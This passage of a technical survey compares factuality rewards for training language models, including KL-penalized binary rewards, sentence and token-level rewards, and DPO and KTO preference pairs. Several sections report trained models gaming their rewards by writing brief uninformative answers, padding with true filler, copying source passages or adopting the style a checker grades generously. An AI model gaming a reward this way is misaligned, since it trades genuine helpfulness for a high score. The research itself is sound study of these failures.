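Quality can still fall when those odds are preserved. In this example, the average preference score falls from 0.68 to 0.50 because training removed the answer the judge liked best, and the share of answers that beat the reference falls from 90% to 75%. For a real model, the effect on quality depends on how good its error-free answers already were compared with the rest. AlpacaEval results suggest that for Qwen3-8B they were nearly as good.

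The penalty also preserves the reference model's flaws. If that model pads its answers, as it does here with D, the trained model will go on padding them. The objective favors A over D only as much as the reference model did, so the method cannot make answers clearer, better organized or more relevant except by accident. A small preference term could make these improvements. Adding 0.01·q to the reward would, in theory, multiply the odds of A over D by e^(0.01 × 0.4/β), or about 3.8 at β = 0.003.

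### How weak a penalty can be

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) derives an identity that shows how much protection a given β offers. The amount by which a model π falls short of the best attainable value of the objective is exactly

β · KL( π ‖ π* )

A model that always writes C has a KL divergence of log(1/0.05), or about 3, from the ideal model in the example. At β = 0.003, it loses only 0.009, less than a hundredth of the reward for one passing answer. At β = 0.001, it loses 0.003. Even if the ideal model wrote C only once in a million answers, always writing C would lose about 0.04 at β = 0.003.

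These losses are small compared with what a model can gain from brevity. The formula for the ideal model assumes that the model can tell exactly which texts will pass. A real model is often unsure which of its claims are wrong, so it learns from the average pass rate of each kind of answer. As with a hard gate, that rate is higher for short answers. If one-sentence answers pass ten percentage points more often than twelve-claim answers, that advantage outweighs the penalty at both settings.

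In the ablation on β, Qwen3-8B trained at β = 0.001 maximized its reward, as expected, with brief, uninformative answers. Its hallucination rate fell, but so did its AlpacaEval win rate. At β = 0.003, the answers stayed informative. The ideal models for the two values would be almost identical, since e^(1/β) is larger than 10^144 in both cases, so the difference must come from how training proceeds. A larger β slows the drift towards short answers, and 2,000 steps may not have been enough for the answers to become uninformative. A developer who trains a different model, or trains for longer, would have to find a safe value of β again.

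To find it, the developer would need some measure of quality, such as AlpacaEval, which the researchers used to compare values of β. The method removes the preference score from the reward but still relies on one to choose the strength of the penalty.

### Three alternative rewards

The researchers also replaced the binary verdict with three other factual rewards. All of them led to less useful answers.

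- **VeriScore with a threshold.** An answer earned 1 if at least half of its claims were supported, and 0 otherwise. The reward remained sensitive to writing style, and general quality fell.
- **The share of claims that the evidence does not contradict.** The model wrote statements that were correct but less relevant to the question.
- **A rating from 0 to 10.** The same checker read the whole answer and graded it instead of passing or failing it. The model learned to write in the style that the checker graded generously.

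The second failure is padding, where true filler claims dilute the errors. Under Binary RAR, padding never raises the reward, because no amount of true filler can make up for an error. D earns full marks, but it would have earned them at any length. The reward only encourages the model to say less, and the KL penalty has to counteract this.

The researchers conclude that the method works because it judges the answer as a whole and gives no partial credit. The rating experiment supports the claim about partial credit, since it used the same checker on the same whole answers. But the comparison is imperfect because the rating scale mixed the number of contradictions with the checker's confidence that there was one.

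The threshold experiment provides little evidence about strict rules because its cutoff of one half is very lenient. B passes easily, and would still pass with fifteen unsupported claims out of thirty. A reward that checked claims one at a time and failed an answer for any contradiction would be a better test of whether whole-answer checking matters.

### What the VeriScore baseline contained

Binary RAR's advantage on AlpacaEval depends on the baseline it was compared with. Chen and colleagues had already found that training on precision alone lowers the win rate and adding a judge's verdict to the reward prevents this.

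*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* probably used precision alone as its VeriScore baseline, since it describes VeriScore in the ablations as the percentage of supported claims and mentions neither a verdict nor a bonus for detail. If so, the drop from 54.7 to 42.2 on AlpacaEval may largely repeat what Chen and colleagues saw when they left the verdict out. The experiment is good evidence that Binary RAR protects quality better than precision alone, but it doesn't show that an all-or-nothing reward beats a sum that includes preference.

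### A comparison with the full additive reward

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, ran a comparison that comes closer to settling this. They trained five models with Binary RAR and with a continuous reward that included the detail bonus and a judge's assessment of relevance. The table gives averages over five long-form question sets. F1 is F1@K, which combines precision and recall.

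| Model | F1, untrained | F1, continuous | F1, binary | Precision, untrained | Precision, continuous | Precision, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 55.1 | 55.5 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 60.2 | 60.3 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 62.7 | 64.9 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 56.4 | 54.4 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 62.9 | 63.0 | 62.6 |

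The two rewards never differ by more than 0.7 points of F1, and neither is consistently ahead. On Qwen3-8B, the binary reward raised precision by 2.4 points over the untrained model but lowered recall by 3.2 points.

More surprisingly, neither reward improved accuracy much. Binary RAR raised the precision of Qwen3-8B's biographies from about 24% to 54% in the original experiment, but in this one precision fell from 30.7% to 29.6%. The untrained models had fairly similar precision, so differences in how the two teams measured it probably don't explain the gap, but differences in training might. Luo and colleagues don't report the strength of the KL penalty or the number of steps for these runs, and a strong penalty or a short run would leave the model close to where it started.

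The Llama models improved more, but their gains came entirely from recall. Under the binary reward, Llama-3.1-8B's recall rose from 67.7 to 81.0. The reward is unlikely to have caused this increase, because it gives no credit for additional claims. The researchers first trained these models to reason before answering, which they don't normally do, and that training may account for part of the increase.

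Luo and colleagues ran these comparisons to evaluate their own method, which decides what to say one piece at a time. VeriScore checks each step of the model's written reasoning, and a program labels the step reliable if enough of its claims have support. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer so that its facts come only from reliable steps. The model then learns by imitation to write the reasoning, labels and rewritten answer, so after training it can estimate reliability without looking anything up.

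This raised Qwen3-8B's precision from 60.2 to 70.8 and lowered its recall from 79.4 to 73.1, for an F1 of 69.1. The method improved accuracy far more than either reward did in the same study, though the researchers may have tuned it more carefully than the baselines. Training models to refuse whole questions when unsure did much worse. It cut Qwen3-8B's F1 to 30.2, because a refusal also discards the correct information the model could have given.

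Their justification for the labels makes clear what an all-or-nothing reward leaves out. If a true statement is worth u₁ to the reader and a false one costs u₂, the model should include a statement when its probability of being true is at least

u₂ / (u₁ + u₂)

If a false claim does three times as much harm as a true one does good, a claim is worth including only when it is at least 75% likely to be true. Under an all-or-nothing reward, an extra claim can never turn a failing answer into a passing one, so the benefit of a true claim, u₁, is effectively zero and the threshold rises to 100%. Only the pull toward the reference model then keeps uncertain but useful claims in the answer.

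### A stricter rule and its side effects

Wang and colleagues used a stricter reward that failed an answer if any sentence was unsupported, which shortened the answers of Qwen3-4B and a distilled DeepSeek-R1. They also measured its effects beyond factual questions. The table shows two measures of quality. The first is how much of a question's checklist of key points the answer covered, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second is how often a judge preferred the model's creative writing to that of a fixed baseline.

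| Reward | Qwen, coverage | Qwen, writing wins | DeepSeek, coverage | DeepSeek, writing wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.46 | 20.8% | 0.36 | 4.6% |
| All-or-nothing | 0.33 | 10.8% | 0.16 | 1.6% |
| All-or-nothing, detail, verdict | 0.42 | 20.6% | 0.22 | 2.4% |

The all-or-nothing reward roughly halved Qwen's wins in creative writing and cut DeepSeek's by almost two thirds. The last row shows the results after adding a detail bonus and a judge's verdict, each with a weight of 0.1. These additions brought Qwen's writing back to its original level, but the share of its answers that were fully supported fell from 41% to 31%. DeepSeek recovered little of its loss with the same additions.

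These losses contrast with the stable AlpacaEval scores under Binary RAR. One likely reason is the stricter rule, under which each additional sentence puts the reward at greater risk. A weak or missing KL penalty may be another. Stories contain few facts to check, so a decline in creative writing looks like the drift that the penalty is meant to prevent, and Wang and colleagues' published training settings list no KL coefficient. Repeating their experiment at several values of β would show how much of the decline comes from the reward and how much from the penalty setting.

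## Rewards for each sentence or segment

All the merge rules so far give each answer a single reward, and GRPO applies the resulting advantage to every token. With an all-or-nothing reward, the error-rich answer B gets an advantage of −0.75 in the group of four invented answers. The update makes B's 27 supported claims less probable along with its three unsupported ones.

Some of these unfair penalties cancel out over many samples, because supported claims also appear in answers that pass. Others remain, because details appear mostly in long answers, which fail more often. *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured the mismatch by having Qwen3-8B answer financial questions from supplied documents, eight times each. On average, 2.77% of an answer's tokens were wrong, yet almost 95% of the groups of eight contained at least one answer with an error. Training on preference pairs has the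 same problem, because it reinforces false sentences in the preferred answer and suppresses true ones in the rejected answer (*Mask-DPO*, 2025).

The obvious remedy is to reward each part of an answer separately.

### Three scoring models at three scales

This approach to long answers goes back to Fine-Grained RLHF, which Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. It uses three scoring models:

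- The **relevance** model reads sub-sentences, which end at commas and semicolons. It gives −1 for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text and +1 otherwise.
- The **factuality** model checks each sentence against supplied passages and gives +1 or −1.
- The **completeness** model gives the whole answer one score.

The researchers chose these scales because annotators rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed fairly well on whether a sub-sentence was irrelevant or a sentence was false. The completeness reward is still a kind of preference score, because its model learned from pairs of answers to give a higher score to the one with less missing information.

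The reward for token t is

r_t = Σ_k Σ_j w_k · R_k(x, y, j) · [t ends segment j] − β · log( π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t) )

Here k indexes the three scoring models, and j indexes the segments each one scores. The bracket equals 1 at the last token of a segment and 0 elsewhere, a_t is the token, and s_t is the question plus the text so far. The weights w_k are 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. The last term is the KL penalty, applied at each token. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), can use rewards at any token and estimates future reward with a second model.

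In the paper's illustration, a model is asked whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. Its first sentence, that boiling takes longer there, is relevant but false and earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The second, that water boils at a lower temperature at altitude, is relevant and true and earns 0.8. Completeness adds 0.3 at the end. The penalty now falls on the false sentence, but other sentences can still compensate for it, and the total is +0.9 even though the direct answer is wrong.

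### Results against preference-only training

Wu and colleagues built the QA-Feedback dataset from ambiguous factual questions and passages that contain the answers. They first trained T5-large, a small Google model, on 1,000 human-written answers. Annotators then marked the errors in its answers to about 2,800 other training questions and, separately, compared pairs of its answers. Each task took about six minutes per question.

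Annotators compared the fine-grained model's answers to 200 test questions with those of a model trained on preferences alone. They rated the fine-grained model's answer better on 61 questions, worse on 49, and tied on the rest, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The difference in completeness was clearer, with 39 wins and 19 losses for the fine-grained model. Training on preferences alone also reduced factual errors, but it made the answers less relevant than before.

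It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from where the rewards are placed. The relevance model was right on 69.6% of sub-sentences and the factuality model on 77.8% of sentences, and the completeness model ranked 70.9% of pairs correctly. The general preference model ranked only 57.2% of its pairs correctly, not much better than guessing. A better preference model might have produced equally good results.

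A second experiment in the same paper separates the two explanations. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using the same toxicity scorer either once at the end or after every sentence. Each sentence's reward was the drop in toxicity it caused, so the sentence rewards added up to the whole-text reward plus a constant. The average worst-case toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with the sentence rewards. Assigning rewards to specific sentences does seem to help, though these texts had at most 48 tokens.

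The next table shows the question-answering results when the researchers changed the relevance weight or removed a scoring model. The relevance and factuality columns give the share of segments that the scoring model accepted.

| Setting | Question set | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance weight 0.4 | test | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 75 |
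| Relevance weight 0.3 | test | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 99 |
| Relevance weight 0.2 | test | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 110 |
| All three models | development | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| No relevance model | development | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| No factuality model | development | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| No completeness model | development | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

When trained without the relevance model, the model copied long stretches of the passages. Removing the factuality model instead made it answer directly, but it ignored the passages and invented facts. Raising the relevance weight had a milder form of this second effect, making answers shorter and more often false.

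### When an extra sentence pays

The jump to 179 follows from simple arithmetic. Let p be the probability that the factuality model accepts an extra sentence. With +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, the sentence adds

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

to the expected reward, so it pays whenever p is above one half. If rejection costs k instead of 1, the threshold becomes k/(k + 1), as in Luo and colleagues' rule for including uncertain claims.

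Wu and colleagues used k = 1, and the factuality model accepted 73.5% of the sentences in the development set before reinforcement learning. With no relevance model, nearly any sentence of ordinary quality was worth adding.

The relevance term changes the calculation. If s is the probability that the relevance model accepts the extra sentence, and the sentence has no internal commas, its expected reward is

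0.5·(2p − 1) + 0.3·(2s − 1)

Suppose the model adds to its answer about boiling water that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen. The factuality model accepts this sentence with probability 0.95, which adds 0.45 to the reward. If the relevance model always rejects the sentence, it loses 0.3 but still gains 0.15 overall. If the relevance model wrongly accepts it three times in ten, the average gain is 0.33. Even a sentence that is certain to fail on relevance raises the reward when its factuality probability p is above 80%, and true filler is usually well above that.

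A larger relevance weight would stop this but could reward relevant sentences that are false. With scores of +1 and −1, a true but irrelevant sentence earns the factuality weight minus the relevance weight, and a relevant but false one earns the negative of that amount. One of the two therefore earns a positive reward unless the weights are equal, in which case both earn zero. Commas make the problem worse because they divide a sentence into sub-sentences that each earn a relevance reward. Under the published weights, a false sentence with two relevant sub-sentences earns 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1.

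Making each penalty twice the corresponding bonus solves the problem for single-clause sentences. True filler then earns 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and a relevant falsehood earns 0.3 − 1.0 = −0.7. The table applies these rules to the four invented answers, leaving out completeness. Each claim counts as a separate sentence, and all of D's claims count as irrelevant and all the others as relevant.

| Rule | A, accurate | B, rich with errors | C, evasive | D, padded |
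|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality only | 6.0 | 12.0 | 0.5 | 20.0 |
| Factuality and relevance | 9.6 | 21.0 | 0.8 | 8.0 |
| Same, with double penalties | 9.6 | 19.5 | 0.8 | −4.0 |

Relevance moves D from first place to third, and double penalties put it last. B stays ahead of A because the rewards add up, and B has 15 more true sentences than A and only three false ones. A would overtake B only if the penalty for a false sentence were more than five times the reward for a true one.

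Filler is common in practice. Amatya and colleagues found it in about two fifths of the long answers from every method that wrote at length. A factuality model may also be unreliable on filler if its training excluded such text. Wu and colleagues, for example, told annotators not to check irrelevant text for factual errors and left those sentences out of the factuality model's training.

### Segment rewards learned from whole-answer preferences

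Marking errors by hand is slow, and large collections of human preferences between whole answers already exist. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) learned segment rewards from such preferences in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*. They start a new segment wherever a language model is very unsure of the next token, on the theory that words within a phrase are easier to predict than the start of a new one. A second model scores each segment, and the answer's score is the average of its segment scores. Training adjusts this second model so that the averages predict which answer people preferred.

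They then trained Phi3-mini, a small Microsoft model, with rewards at different scales. AlpacaEval is shown with its correction for length.

| Reward for each | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Characters per AlpacaEval answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 18.9% | 25.1% | 1,473 |
| Whole answer | 27.1% | 31.3% | 2,164 |
| Sentence | 25.6% | 32.8% | 2,626 |
| Segment | 31.1% | 34.0% | 2,257 |
| Token | 27.8% | 27.2% | 1,940 |

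Segment rewards worked best, and sentence rewards produced the longest answers without a clear gain in quality. Segment rewards also encourage padding, because the scoring model learns from the average over segments but PPO maximizes their sum, so an extra segment raises the total if its reward is above zero. Yin and colleagues subtract the typical reward at each position, so a segment adds to the total only if it is better than usual there. When they skipped this normalization, the AlpacaEval score fell to 19.6% and the answers grew to 2,446 characters.

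*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) defines a sentence's reward as the change it causes in the score of the text so far, much as Wu and colleagues did for toxicity. If all sentences had equal weight, these changes would add up to the final score, as in an ordinary whole-answer model, so the method learns a weight for each sentence. It beat a whole-answer model by 2.7% on RewardBench, a test of scoring models. Yin and colleagues got weaker results for sentences, but these don't contradict this finding because they also ended "sentences" at commas and colons and used a different scoring method.

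Both methods learn only from judgments of whole answers. The scoring model must infer which segments made people prefer an answer, and nobody checks whether those segments are true. One preferred answer in Yin and colleagues' data names bristlecone pines as the longest-lived trees and gives their age as about 4,000 years, details the researchers highlight as the reason it is better. A wrong age stated just as precisely might well earn the same reward.

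### A critic for each claim

In *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Llama3-8B to check facts. The resulting model, FenCE, labels a claim as supported, contradicted or unverified and explains the verdict in a short critique. The training data came from public datasets of human judgments. A larger model wrote the critiques, and the researchers kept only those whose verdict matched the human label. On a benchmark of ten fact-checking datasets, FenCE reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 66.4% for Llama3-8B before this training and 75.3% for GPT-4.

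When FenCE rejects a claim in a draft, the researchers ask the model that wrote the draft whether the claim is true. If the model answers "unknown", they have it delete the claim, because training on facts a model barely knows can teach it to guess. Otherwise, the model uses FenCE's critique to correct the claim.

FenCE then scores every original and revised answer by its share of factual claims, and the writing model learns from the best answers and from pairs of better and worse ones. Although FenCE criticizes specific parts of an answer, the training signal ranks whole answers and includes no preference score. On biographies, Llama3-8B's precision rose from 51.0% to 65.4%, and correct claims per answer rose from 17.8 to 20.4. Ranking unrevised answers with FenCE raised precision to only 60.9%. Adding corrections raised it to 64.4%, and deleting obscure claims instead of correcting them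 raised it to 65.4%.

### Sending claim verdicts back to the tokens

A program can also trace each verdict to the words that caused it and reward those words during reinforcement learning. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) did this in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*. The model being trained splits its own answer into statements, checks them against reference documents and rates how informative each one is from 1 to 5. A text-matching program finds each statement in the answer and puts the truthfulness reward on its last token. A separate reward for informativeness, meant to discourage very brief answers, rises with the logarithm of a sentence's total rating, so each additional detail adds less. The rating is the holistic part, since the model is given the question and the whole answer when it rates each statement.

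Wen and colleagues compared this with giving the same feedback once per sentence or once per answer. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on biographies.

| Feedback given | Precision | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 46.7% | 20.9 | 23.1 | 73% |
| Once per answer | 49.3% | 20.2 | 20.0 | 65% |
| Once per sentence | 50.6% | 19.7 | 18.4 | 64% |
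| For each statement | 52.3% | 17.5 | 15.5 | 59% |

Finer feedback made the model more accurate but more cautious, despite the reward for informativeness. The drawback was smaller for Llama-3.1-8B. With feedback for each statement, its precision rose from 48.7% to 55.8% and its number of correct claims barely changed, though it too answered fewer questions than before training.

BALTO, the method of Li and colleagues, is more precise about where the penalty goes. If an answer gives the wrong percentage for a fall in revenue, only the tokens of the number get an advantage of −1. The tokens of supported claims share an equal amount of positive advantage:

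advantage of each supported token = (number of wrong tokens) / (number of supported tokens)

If B's errors occupy 6 tokens and its supported claims 270, each supported token gets about +0.02. The advantages add up to zero in an answer with both kinds of token, and an answer without errors has no advantage on any token. D is therefore not rewarded for its padding, nor A for being better than C. Unlike a hard gate, BALTO still provides a signal when every sampled answer contains an error.

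Li and colleagues tested other amounts of credit on the financial questions. In the table, informativeness measures how well an answer preserves the information in the untrained model's answer.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Answers without errors | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | reference |
| One reward per answer, the share of correct claims | 91.7% | 51.1% |
| BALTO | 92.5% | 57.9% |
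| No credit for supported tokens | 78.2% | 36.1% |
| Fixed credit of 0.3 | 40.6% | 62.4% |
| Fixed credit of 1 | 49.6% | 77.4% |

The last row comes close to testing the padding threshold. With +1 for a supported token and −1 for a wrong one, the model wrote more informative answers, but half of them contained an error. Compared with giving one reward per answer, BALTO mainly preserved more information, but with the smaller Qwen3-4B it mainly raised the share of answers without errors, from 78.2% to 88.7%. No part of BALTO's reward measures overall quality, and even BALTO's answers lost a good deal of information.

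Such precise penalties also require a reliable checker. In a human review of 90 samples, BALTO's checker was wrong about roughly one in five of the claims it flagged. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled 20% of supported tokens as wrong, the share of answers without errors fell to 76.5%. When they instead left 20% of the wrong tokens unflagged, it fell only to 87.5%.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, set the padding threshold explicitly. Their model lists its claims with a confidence for each, and the reward is the sum of (z − 0.6) over the claims, where z is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for a wrong one. A correct claim adds 0.4 and a wrong one subtracts 0.6, so including a claim raises the expected reward if it is more than 60% likely to be correct. If the list fails a relevance check, it gets −1 instead. That penalty is too small for some answers, because a relevant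 list with two wrong claims and no correct ones scores even lower, at −1.2.

The sum is still one number per answer, though it affects only the tokens of the claims, not the confidence estimates. This stage of training raised accuracy on biographies only from 64.7% to 65.9%. The previous stage, which taught the model to give realistic confidence estimates, had raised it from 49.2% to 64.7%. The system drops low-confidence claims before it writes the final answer, so knowing which claims to drop probably mattered more than the claim reward.

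### Errors that span sentences

Some errors can't be traced to a single sentence. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) builds test cases by splitting a true story into events and retelling them in a false order, so the story is wrong even though every event happened. True statements can also imply something false. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a couple who fight and break up. An account of these two events suggests that the fight caused the breakup, which is misleading if the man had already decided to leave. A checker that scores each claim separately would rate both texts as fully accurate.

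Reading more text at once helps with some of these cases. Wu and colleagues' factuality model takes the whole answer as input when it evaluates a sentence. *Thomson* (2026), which describes rewards for long research reports, extracts claims from whole paragraphs and checks them against one another. A claim without a citation can count as supported if it follows from claims that the report has already established. The program then averages the verdicts into one score for the whole report, so the score again doesn't show where the unsupported claims are.

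A checker can detect a contradiction without identifying which sentence to penalize. If the third sentence gives one date for an event and the ninth gives another, the contradiction appears only in the ninth, but the third may be the wrong one. Penalizing both would discourage a true statement, and penalizing only the later one would sometimes train the model to repeat an earlier mistake.

Omissions are even harder to penalize locally. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) notes that a set of true facts can mislead when caveats or counterevidence are missing. If an answer recommends a drug but leaves out a dangerous interaction, the missing warning has no tokens to penalize. Wu and colleagues' annotators could mark missing information only against the answer as a whole, and their completeness reward is applied only at the last token.

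## Building factuality into preference pairs

Every reward so far, whether for a whole answer or a single token, is a number that the training algorithm uses directly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead uses pairs of answers to the same question, with the better one labeled. A developer using DPO therefore has to combine factuality with preference earlier, when choosing which answers to pair and which of the two to label as better.

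### How a pair changes the model

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the formula for the best possible model under a KL penalty, in which an answer's probability is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r/β). Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + a term that is the same for every answer to x

A model's own probabilities therefore imply a reward for each answer. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the shared term cancels. For a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

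L = −log σ(β·m), where m = log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) )

Here m is how far training has shifted the log-odds between the two answers in favor of the chosen one. It is zero at the start, when the model and the reference are identical. Each update pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down in proportion to σ(−βm), which starts at 0.5. With β = 0.1, this weight drops to 0.12 by the time m reaches 20, so a pair the model has already learned has little further effect. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities, it can fall while both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected answer's log-probability falls faster.

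This loss includes neither precision nor the preference score. If A, the accurate answer, is chosen over B, which has many errors, training moves the model towards A in every way the two differ. A has no errors, but it also has fewer than half as many true claims as B and is probably much shorter, and the pair doesn't show which difference mattered.

### The first factuality pairs

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, built their pairs from truthfulness alone. They had Llama-1-7B write ten short biographies of each of 296 people and, for each of 150 medical conditions, six answers to each of six questions. They scored every response for truthfulness and formed all possible pairs of responses to the same prompt, which gave 45 pairs for each person. They used the higher-scoring response in each pair as the chosen one and discarded only ties.

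One version of the score was FActScore's precision. For the other, which needed no reference text, a program turned each claim into a question, Llama-1-7B answered it 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of answers that matched the most common one.

Training on FActScore pairs cut Llama-2-7B's wrong claims per biography from 5.2 to 2.0 and raised its correct claims from 12.2 to 17.1. On medical questions, wrong claims fell from 6.8 to 3.5 and correct ones rose slightly. Training on pairs based on the model's confidence removed almost as many errors from biographies but added no correct claims. Human raters confirmed the gain on the older Llama-1, whose accuracy on biographies rose from 58% to 85%.

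The style of the answers also changed. GPT-4 judged Llama-1's answers less conversational than before in 31 of 40 cases, and some biographies now listed accurate facts out of chronological order. Tian and colleagues left open how to combine factuality rankings with ordinary preference rewards.

### Two kinds of pair

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) first ran a small experiment on where the chosen answers should come from. Biographies that Llama-2-7B wrote with retrieved documents were more precise than those it wrote from memory, 55% against 39%. But when they trained the model with the retrieval-based biographies as chosen answers and the ones from memory as rejected answers, its precision fell from 35.7% to 23.5% and errors per biography rose from 24 to 35. The chosen answers contained facts the model didn't know, and it apparently learned to write in that much detail anyway.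 When both answers in a pair came from the model's memory, precision rose from 37.9% to 41.6%.

For the main experiment, Llama-2-70B wrote four answers to each of 20,000 instructions and rated them from 1 to 5 for how well they followed the instruction. The highest- and lowest-rated answers formed a pair. The researchers also asked the model whether each instruction called for factual knowledge. A request for a brief history of coffee does, but a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon does not.

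Each fact-based instruction could then supply a second pair, made of the most and least precise of the same four answers. The researchers dropped this factuality pair if the two answers' ratings for following the instruction differed by more than 0.5. That left 3,315 factuality pairs and 18,454 ordinary ones.

The table shows the effect of each kind. The win rate is against the model trained on instruction-following pairs alone.

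| Pairs used | Win rate | Biography precision | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Instruction-following | 50.0% | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Factuality | 40.8% | 47.1% | 19.8 | 23.9 |
| Both | 51.7% | 44.9% | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Both, with a more factual starting model | 51.2% | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 |

Training on instruction-following pairs added 3.5 correct claims and 8.2 wrong ones to the average biography. Training on factuality pairs alone removed some of each and lost much of the gain in win rate. Training on both kept the full win rate but only returned precision to its starting level.

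In the last row, the researchers also changed the stage before DPO. For fact-based instructions, they trained the model to imitate its own answers instead of human ones, again to avoid teaching it to state facts it hadn't already learned. This change accounts for 3.0 points of the full method's 5.6-point gain in biography precision over ordinary training. Amatya and colleagues later reproduced a gain in factuality, but not the claim that it comes without a loss of helpfulness.

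The choice of instructions for the factuality pairs also affected the results. When Lin and colleagues built pairs from every instruction, including the creative ones, precision rose by almost two points but the win rate fell from 51.7% to 46.8%.

This design has no explicit weight on factuality, but the mixing ratio acts as one. Training drew equally from the two sets even though the factuality set was less than a fifth the size of the other, so each factuality pair came up more than five times as often. The researchers also tried selecting the answers in the factuality set by a weighted sum of the instruction rating plus five times precision. Precision was 45.1% instead of 44.9%, and the win rate dropped to 50.1%.

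### Labels for answers and sentences

DPO can't easily reward individual sentences, because two sampled answers rarely contain sentences that match up. Huang and Chen (2024), in *FactAlign*, got around this with Kahneman–Tversky optimization, or KTO, which labels each text separately as desirable or undesirable. Let r = log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), and let z₀ be the model's average drift from the reference, measured as a KL divergence. Training then tries to increase

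σ(β(r − z₀)) for a desirable text, and σ(β(z₀ − r)) for an undesirable one

A whole answer counted as desirable if its F1@100 was above 0.75. A sentence counted as desirable only if the evidence supported every claim in it. The algorithm treated the text before each sentence as part of the question. The total loss was the loss for whole answers plus twice the loss for sentences.

The preference data came from UltraFeedback, a separate dataset of general comparisons, with each pair split into a desirable and an undesirable answer. In each round, the current model answered new questions and the checker labeled its answers. The next table shows the results for Gemma-2B.

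| Training | F1@100 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 77.4% |
| Three rounds | 86.5 | 79.6% |
| One round | 77.1 | 78.4% |
| One round, no sentence labels | 73.1 | 73.3% |
| One round, no general preference data | 61.3 | 65.7% |
| One round, no factuality data | 68.9 | 69.9% |

Sentence labels raised F1@100 by four points and precision by five. Leaving out the general preference data hurt performance most, because the model overfitted and began to repeat itself. In this case, factuality training needed the preference data to keep the text readable.

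Most of the overall gain came from the number of claims per answer, which doubled from 67 to 135, while precision rose by only two points. The label favors answers with more claims, since even one with perfect precision needs 60 claims to reach an F1@100 of 0.75.

Amatya and colleagues retested the released Llama-3-8B version on a newer set of questions. It beat its starting model by 2.7 points of F1@100, compared with 7.3 in the original tests. The gain also took a different form, with precision rising from 67.5% to 73.0% while the number of claims hardly changed. When they retrained Gemma-2B without the general preference data, its F1@100 fell by 2.6 points, in line with the ablation.

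### Matching pairs by length

Li and colleagues at Baidu argue that methods that train on fixed factuality data often favor precision over recall, which makes models too cautious. One likely reason is that answers without false statements tend to be shorter, so the chosen answers in a factuality set are shorter on average. Chen and colleagues explain that models trained with DPO learn this pattern and produce much shorter answers.

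Training on factuality pairs doesn't always shorten answers. Factuality pairs alone shortened *FLAME*'s biographies by about 5% but lengthened its answers to general instructions by 29%. In the 2023 experiments, FActScore pairs cut the number of claims per biography from 25.9 to 18.6 for Llama-1 but raised it from 17.4 to 19.1 for Llama-2. How strongly a model learns brevity presumably depends on how consistently the chosen answers are shorter than the rejected ones.

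To break the pattern, Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and picked the pair with the largest gap in precision that met two conditions:

P_w − P_l > 0.1 and | 1 − l_w / l_l | ≤ 0.1

Here l is length, and the subscripts w and l again mark the chosen and rejected answers. The first condition removes pairs whose gap is so small that it might be noise. The second requires the chosen answer's length to be within 10% of the rejected answer's. About 3,700 of the 4,000 questions yielded such a pair, and Chen and colleagues used these pairs to train a DPO baseline for comparison with reinforcement learning.

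The two conditions together rule out any pair that differs only by deletion. Suppose all claims are equally long, and the chosen answer is the rejected one with some false claims removed. The length condition allows the removal of at most a tenth of the claims. If that removes every error, precision rises from 90% to 100%, and the gap of exactly 0.1 is too small to pass. If any errors remain, the gap is smaller. Every pair that passes must therefore have true claims in the chosen answer where the rejected one has false claims, so the model can't satisfy the training signal just by leaving things out.

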